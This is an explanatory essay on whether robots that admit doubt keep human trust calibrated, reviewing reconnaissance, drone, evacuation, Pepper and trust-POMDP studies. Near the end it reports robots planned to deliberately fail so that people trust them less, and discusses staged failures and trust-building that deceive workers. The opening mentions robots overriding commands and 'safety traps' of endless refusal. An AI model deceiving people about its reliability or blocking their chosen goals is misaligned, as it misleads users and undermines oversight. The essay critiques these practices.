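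A person's right to choose the goal need not include control over every movement. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes a scheme in which assistive robots, such as guide robots, can respond to a doubtful command by proposing another plan, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the command to prevent harm. A blind person would decide where to go, but the robot could refuse to step in front of a car. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig (2026) models a helper that knows of dangers the person can't see, and identifies what he calls "safety traps". In such a trap, the robot would avoid harm indefinitely by refusing every gap in the traffic, and the person would never cross the road.

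## Does admitting doubt keep trust at the right level?

A person walking with a guide robot has to decide at every kerb whether to cross when the robot does. Ideally she would follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, but at the kerb she can't tell which it is. Many designers hope that if a robot signals when it is unsure, people will rely on it where it is reliable and on themselves elsewhere. Researchers use the term "trust calibration" for this match between people's trust in a robot and its reliability.

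How often people follow a robot doesn't show whether their trust is calibrated. Suppose a robot's yes-or-no advice is right nine times in ten. One person follows a random 90% of it, and another follows exactly the 90% that is right. They rely on the robot equally often, but the first is right 82% of the time and the second is always right. It is more informative to measure the share of right advice that people follow (a) separately from the share of wrong advice that they follow (b). Admitting doubt helps if it raises a or lowers b.

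### A scout with a faulty camera

The best evidence that admitting doubt keeps trust at the right level comes from an online game. Wang, Pynadath and Hill, in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, had people search a simulated town in three missions of eight buildings each. A robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The person then chose whether to put on protective gear, which took time. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to restart its search of the town.

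The robot's software used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for planning under uncertainty. The model includes the possible states of the world, the robot's actions and how they change the state, the possible sensor readings in each state, and a reward for each result. The robot can't see directly whether gunmen are inside, so it keeps a probability for each state and picks the action with the best expected reward. Wang and colleagues wrote sentence templates that turn parts of this model into explanations. One template gives the robot's probability, as in "I am 78% confident about this assessment", and another lists what each sensor has detected.

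Some participants worked with a robot that was always right. Others had one whose camera missed gunmen, so that it declared about one building in six safe when it was dangerous. A companion paper, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, covers 202 people and one more kind of explanation. Nearly all the averages that the two papers share are identical, so they seem to describe one experiment and should count as one piece of evidence. These are the results for the faulty robot:

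| What the robot added to its verdict | Reported trust (1 to 7) | Advice followed | Right decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.31 | 74% | 72% | 52% |
| Readings from two sensors | 4.28 | 77% | 74% | 43% |
| Readings from three sensors | 6.07 | 82% | 87% | 94% |
| Its confidence | 6.15 | 85% | 92% | 97% |

The last two explanations significantly improved trust, decisions and mission success. The share of advice that people followed did not change significantly, but they became much better at choosing which advice to follow. If the robot is wrong one time in six, then

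advice followed = (5/6) × a + (1/6) × b

right decisions = (5/6) × a + (1/6) × (1 − b).

Solving these for the silent robot shows that people followed 78% of its right advice (a) and 57% of its wrong advice (b). When the robot stated its confidence, they followed 96% of its right advice and 28% of its wrong advice. The figures are rough because teams that restarted met some buildings twice, but the change is large.

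The confidence figure helped because it tended to be lower when the robot was wrong. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone could still pick up hostile talk, and the conflict lowered the software's probability for "safe". The two-sensor explanation left out the microphone. People could learn from it that the camera was unreliable, but not whether to wear the gear this time. They trusted that robot no more than the one that gave no explanation. So explaining its sensors did not increase trust in the robot unless the explanation helped people decide.

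Reported trust is harder to interpret. Without explanations, people rated the perfect robot at 6.39 and the faulty one at 4.31. When both robots stated their confidence, the ratings were 6.18 and 6.15. If trust should match a robot's own accuracy, stating confidence made trust less calibrated, because people rated the faulty robot almost as highly as the perfect one. Wang and colleagues argue that a faulty robot that helps people spot its errors is more useful than a silent one, and may deserve the extra trust.

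That seems right for the pair's results, but it would be wrong for a manager deciding which robot to send for repair. People who saw only the confidence figure felt they understood how the faulty robot made its decisions (5.51 out of 7, against 3.66 with no explanation), though nobody could learn from a percentage that the camera is broken. They might also trust the robot just as much in a building where its microphone is useless.

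People may be less likely to follow a robot's correct advice when it states its doubt. They followed 88% of the perfect robot's advice when it gave its confidence and 93% when it gave none. The difference was not significant, but a robot that is always right and reports 78% confidence gives people a reason to put on gear they don't need.

### Advice from a coin toss

The scout expressed more doubt about some buildings than about others. A robot can also give a single general warning that it makes mistakes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested what people do after such a warning.

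Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as enemies and four as civilian allies. One picture then came back without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or an ally. They rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100, then heard a robot's opinion. After that they could change their answer, and they rated their confidence again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible. It agreed or disagreed at random, and participants never learned which answers were right.

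| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Answers right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Change in confidence after agreement | +16 | +16 |
| Change in confidence when people resisted disagreement | −9 | −8 |

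The university's announcement, UC Merced's *Study* (2024), reports that accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, but this covers only the half of trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, people nearly always kept their first answer, so accuracy over all trials fell to about 63% in the laboratory and 53% online, still worse than the person would have done alone. The online figure of 41.3% is also puzzlingly low. If people had reversed two thirds of their answers at random, 45% would have been right afterwards, and the paper reports that they were less likely to reverse right answers than wrong ones.

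People were more reluctant to switch to the robot's answer when they had first seen civilians than when they had first seen enemies, which suggests that they took the killing seriously and that those who switched were not being careless. Their own doubt played a large part. In the laboratory, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence in it at 66 on average, compared with 49 for people who switched. After switching, their confidence averaged 48, so they followed the robot without much belief that it was right.

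Switching made sense given what participants believed. Online participants rated the robot's ability at this task at 3.8 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.9, and someone who disagrees with a better partner should usually adopt the partner's answer. Their belief was wrong, but they had almost no way to correct it. If errors are independent, a person who is right 72% of the time and a robot that is right 80% of the time will disagree in about 4.4 out of 12 trials. The random robot disagreed in about six. Six disagreements are only about 1.5 times as likely with a random robot as with the accurate one, so they are very weak evidence of a fault.

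A general warning such as "I can make mistakes" also doesn't help people decide when to reject the robot's opinion, because it applies equally to all 12 trials. It may still have lowered people's overall estimate of the robot, but the experiment can't show whether it did, since it had no group without the warning. Any such drop was far too small.

The robot's body made little difference to how persuasive it was. In the laboratory, a life-sized humanoid was no more persuasive than the same figure projected on a screen. Online, people reversed 68% of their answers when an animated humanoid disagreed and 65% when a box-like machine disagreed in a line of text. People who thought the robot was more intelligent reversed their answers more often.

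### Following a lost robot into a fire

In an emergency, the person has to decide at once. This line of work started with Robinette and colleagues' *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot guided people through a building on an ordinary errand, and then the researchers released artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it navigate badly. That group is small, so the result would not be surprising even if a fifth of all people would refuse in the same situation.

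Robinette and colleagues also tried robots that made obvious errors during the emergency. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), some people still followed the robot's directions to a dark room blocked by furniture. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, told the Georgia Tech Research Institute that the more important question might now be how to keep people from trusting rescue robots too much.

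Holbrook (2023) used virtual reality because convincing fake emergencies are hard to stage without endangering anybody. People seem to behave much the same in virtual reality as in a physical building. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated an evacuation in a matching virtual building, where a robot again tried to lead people past nearby exits to a distant one. Their choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot were close to those in the physical building.

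In late 2026, Colin Holbrook, Tyler Marghetis and their team at the University of California, Merced, published an experiment in which each participant walked through a virtual building with a robot that got lost twice and admitted it both times. Then a fire or a shooting began. According to the Russian news site Подмосковье сегодня (*За роботом хоть в огонь*), 298 students took part. The Korean journalist 홍 (2026) reports in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* that the team made the fire convincing with a heater and a device around the neck that gave off the smell of smoke, and the shooting with recordings of screams and breaking glass.

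The robot announced an emergency and told people to follow it. Of the people it led towards the danger, 59% followed it past a safe exit or hiding place. The local Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) also reports nearly three in five. When the robot was a humanoid that gestured, 69% followed, compared with somewhat under half for less humanlike machines. Appearance had a much larger effect here than in the drone task. According to Подмосковье сегодня, following also had more to do with liking the robot than with thinking it intelligent.

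홍 reports that when the robot's power went off and its guidance stopped, every participant fled or hid. So participants could look after themselves, and the 59% were not lost or playing around. Most of them would probably have reached safety without the robot.

The result counts against the idea that admitting past mistakes protects people later, but it doesn't show what effect the admissions themselves had. To find out, researchers would have to compare this robot with one that got lost just as often and said nothing. The admissions may have made people more wary, but they may also have made the robot more likeable or led people to think it notices its mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that makes the second possibility plausible. In it, people judged a robot that reacted to its own error with humanlike emotion to be more trustworthy than a neutral robot that made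 no error.

The timing of the doubt matters too. The robot admitted its mistakes on the tour but gave its order to follow without reservation, whereas Wang's scout stated its doubt about the building the person was about to enter. A guide that says "I am not sure this way is safe" during a fire might lose most of its followers, and an experiment should test this.

Other things a robot says in an emergency can make people rely on it more. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, simulated a building evacuation in which the crowd went one way and the robot pointed another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions. This can save lives if the robot has information the crowd lacks, but it can also get people killed if the robot is wrong and explains itself just as fluently.

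### When Pepper interrupts

In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues found that people became suspicious instead. Fifty people talked and made joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Pepper sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted or pushed an illogical suggestion. It nodded, gestured and made eye contact with some participants and kept still with others.

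The errors lowered people's reported trust and the robot's influence on their decisions whether or not the robot moved, but people's brains and hormones responded differently in the two cases. A sensor on the forehead measured oxygen in two regions at the front of the brain. According to DT Next's *New brain study*, a shorter account by the same researchers, one region reacts when something violates an expectation and the other helps people work out what someone else intends. When the animated Pepper made a mistake, activity rose in both regions and became more closely coordinated. Stronger coordination went with a rise in the hormone oxytocin, and people with more oxytocin trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. The still robot's mistakes did not produce this coordinated response.

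Ayaz and colleagues conclude that oxytocin was associated with vigilance here, although its reputation as the love hormone might suggest that it would fall when a partner disappoints. They think people treat an error as a malfunction when the robot is motionless and as bad manners when it is animated.

In this study, a friendly manner did not protect the robot when it failed, although designers sometimes assume that the goodwill it builds will do so. But the participants were all young men, there was only one model of robot, and 50 people divided between two versions is a small sample for testing a chain of effects from the brain through a hormone to trust. The link between oxytocin and distrust is a correlation. The study did not test whether Pepper could win trust back by acknowledging an error or apologising, but the researchers plan to.

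### Why too much trust here and suspicion there?

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compare trust with different things. The evacuation study compared people's willingness to follow the robot with how much trust it deserved. The Pepper study compared trust after errors with trust after good advice. Suppose 90% of people would follow a guide that had never got lost, and 59% would follow one that had got lost twice. A researcher who compares the two groups will correctly report that errors damage trust. A researcher who points out that nobody should follow a guide into a fire will also be correct to report that people trust too much.

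Still, people did react to Pepper's blunders, but in the 2016 fire all 13 people who had seen the robot fail followed it anyway. The emergency may explain some of this. The Merced team argues that extreme stress narrows people's attention and strengthens the urge to stay close to a companion, and a robot that has walked beside them for several minutes can seem like one. Time pressure can't fully explain it, because in the drone task the unmarked picture stayed on the screen for as long as people wanted, and they still gave way to random advice most of the time.

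It probably matters more whether people can see the error. Pepper's participants could tell that it had interrupted them or that its suggestion made no sense. The reconnaissance players found out what was in each building as soon as they entered. The drone operators never found out whether the robot's advice was right, so bad advice could not hurt its reputation. A worker at the packing station is closer to the drone operators, because she no longer sees a bad box once it ships.

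People in the evacuation studies saw the robot fail, and many still followed it. They may have judged that a robot that gets lost on a tour could still have a fire plan. That would be reasonable, since buildings have evacuation plans and a robot might be connected to the alarm system. An apology for a wrong turn doesn't help people judge whether a robot that failed at one job will also fail at another.

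The studies also measured different things. Wang and colleagues found that reported trust and the share of advice followed were only moderately correlated (0.43). In their game, the faulty robot's explanations greatly increased reported trust without significantly changing how often people followed its advice. A study could therefore find a large effect or none, depending on which of the two it measured. Neither measure alone would have shown that people had learned to tell good advice from bad, which was the purpose of the explanations.

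The timing of a robot's failures may also matter. Wang and colleagues mention work by Desai and colleagues in which a drop in a robot's reliability early in the session lowered trust more than the same drop later. People could therefore stay too wary of a robot for months if it makes its worst mistakes in the first week, or trust it too much if it begins to fail after a good year.

### A robot that plans around trust

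If people's trust doesn't settle at the right level by itself, engineers could have the robot adjust it. The reconnaissance scout estimated the danger in each building but not how much its partner trusted it. *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) adds an estimate of trust. Its trust-POMDP treats the person's trust, θ, as another hidden part of the state, which the robot infers from whether the person lets it work or steps in.

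The model has two components that the researchers fitted to data from people. The first describes how trust changes. After each event, such as a success or a failure with a particular object,

new θ = α × θ + β + random noise,

where α and β depend on the event. The second gives the probability that the person will let the robot go ahead, which rises with θ and also depends on what is at stake. The reward measures how well the team does. Because the robot plans several steps ahead, it takes into account that what it does now will change the person's trust, and that this will change what the person allows later.

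Chen and colleagues tested the model on a task where a person and a robot cleared plastic bottles, a can and a wine glass from a table. The person could let the robot move each object or step in and take it. The robot that took the person's trust into account started with objects that wouldn't break if dropped, and left the wine glass until the person had seen it succeed. Teams did better with this robot than with one that ignored trust, both in simulation with 201 people and beside a real robot arm with 20.

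An invented example shows where the gain comes from. Suppose the packing arm succeeds 95% of the time when it moves a tray of glass vials. A success is worth 3, a broken tray is worth −9, and a tray the worker carries herself is worth 0. If she lets the arm move the tray, the average value is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 9 = 2.4. On her first morning there is only a 50% chance that she will, so the average value is 1.2. If the arm first moves three cardboard boxes without trouble and that chance rises to 85%, the average value rises to 2.04, even though the arm is no better at moving glass.

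More trust isn't always better. If the arm drops the tray 40% of the time, letting it try is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9 = −1.8 on average. With an 85% chance that she lets it try, the average payoff is −1.53, so the team would gain if she trusted the arm less. In a longer version of the trust-POMDP work, from 2020, the robot sometimes did best by deliberately failing so that the person would trust it less. In the example, suppose the arm drops a cardboard box on purpose, which lowers the payoff by 0.5, and the chance that she lets it touch the vials falls to 30%. The average payoff is then −0.54 − 0.5 = −1.04, better than −1.53.

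### Correcting trust or manipulating it

The calculation leaves out a third option, in which the arm tells the worker that it drops four trays in ten. If she believes it, she will carry the vials herself and nothing will get broken, for a value of 0. Staging a failure is the better plan only if the robot can't tell her this or she won't believe it.

A staged failure also deceives the worker, who takes the dropped box as evidence of how well the arm handles cardboard when the arm dropped it on purpose. Unless the software labels deliberate failures, they spoil the record that engineers later use to check the arm's calibration.

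Starting with the easy objects can mislead the worker even though each success is real, because moving three cardboard boxes is little evidence of how well a robot handles glass. A robot that is good with glass will start with the boxes to earn trust it deserves. A robot that is bad with glass but is rewarded for the number of trays it moves will do the same, and the worker can't tell the two apart. Whether a trust-managing robot helps her depends on the reward in its software, which somebody else chose. In Chen and colleagues' experiments the reward was the team's performance, but a company could just as easily use sales or the number of recommendations customers accept.

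A robot can influence people's trust without any software that models it. The share of people who followed the gesturing humanoid towards the fire was about 20 percentage points higher than for the plainer machines, although its directions were no better. A designer can therefore get people to rely more on a robot without improving its reliability.

One way to tell correcting trust from manipulating it is to ask whether the method would still work if the person knew about it. A calibrated confidence figure becomes more useful when the worker knows how the software calculates it. A staged drop stops working once she learns that the arm drops things on purpose, and she may then wonder whether its other drops were staged too. By this test, starting with easy objects is acceptable if the arm also shows how often it succeeds with glass, because the worker then doesn't have to infer that from how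 well it handles cardboard.

The objection to relying on honesty is that people may ignore it. The Merced robot admitted two mistakes and most people still followed it into danger, so a rescue engineer might argue for something stronger than words, even if it deceives people for their own good. But everyone in the same experiment got to safety when the robot's power went off, which suggests an alternative that doesn't require deception. A guide robot that can't tell which way is safe could announce that it has stopped guiding and then stand still. That would work best where people can see an exit for themselves, as they could in the virtual building. In thick smoke in an unfamiliar building, they might be better off with a guide that is right 60% of the time, provided they know how accurate it is.
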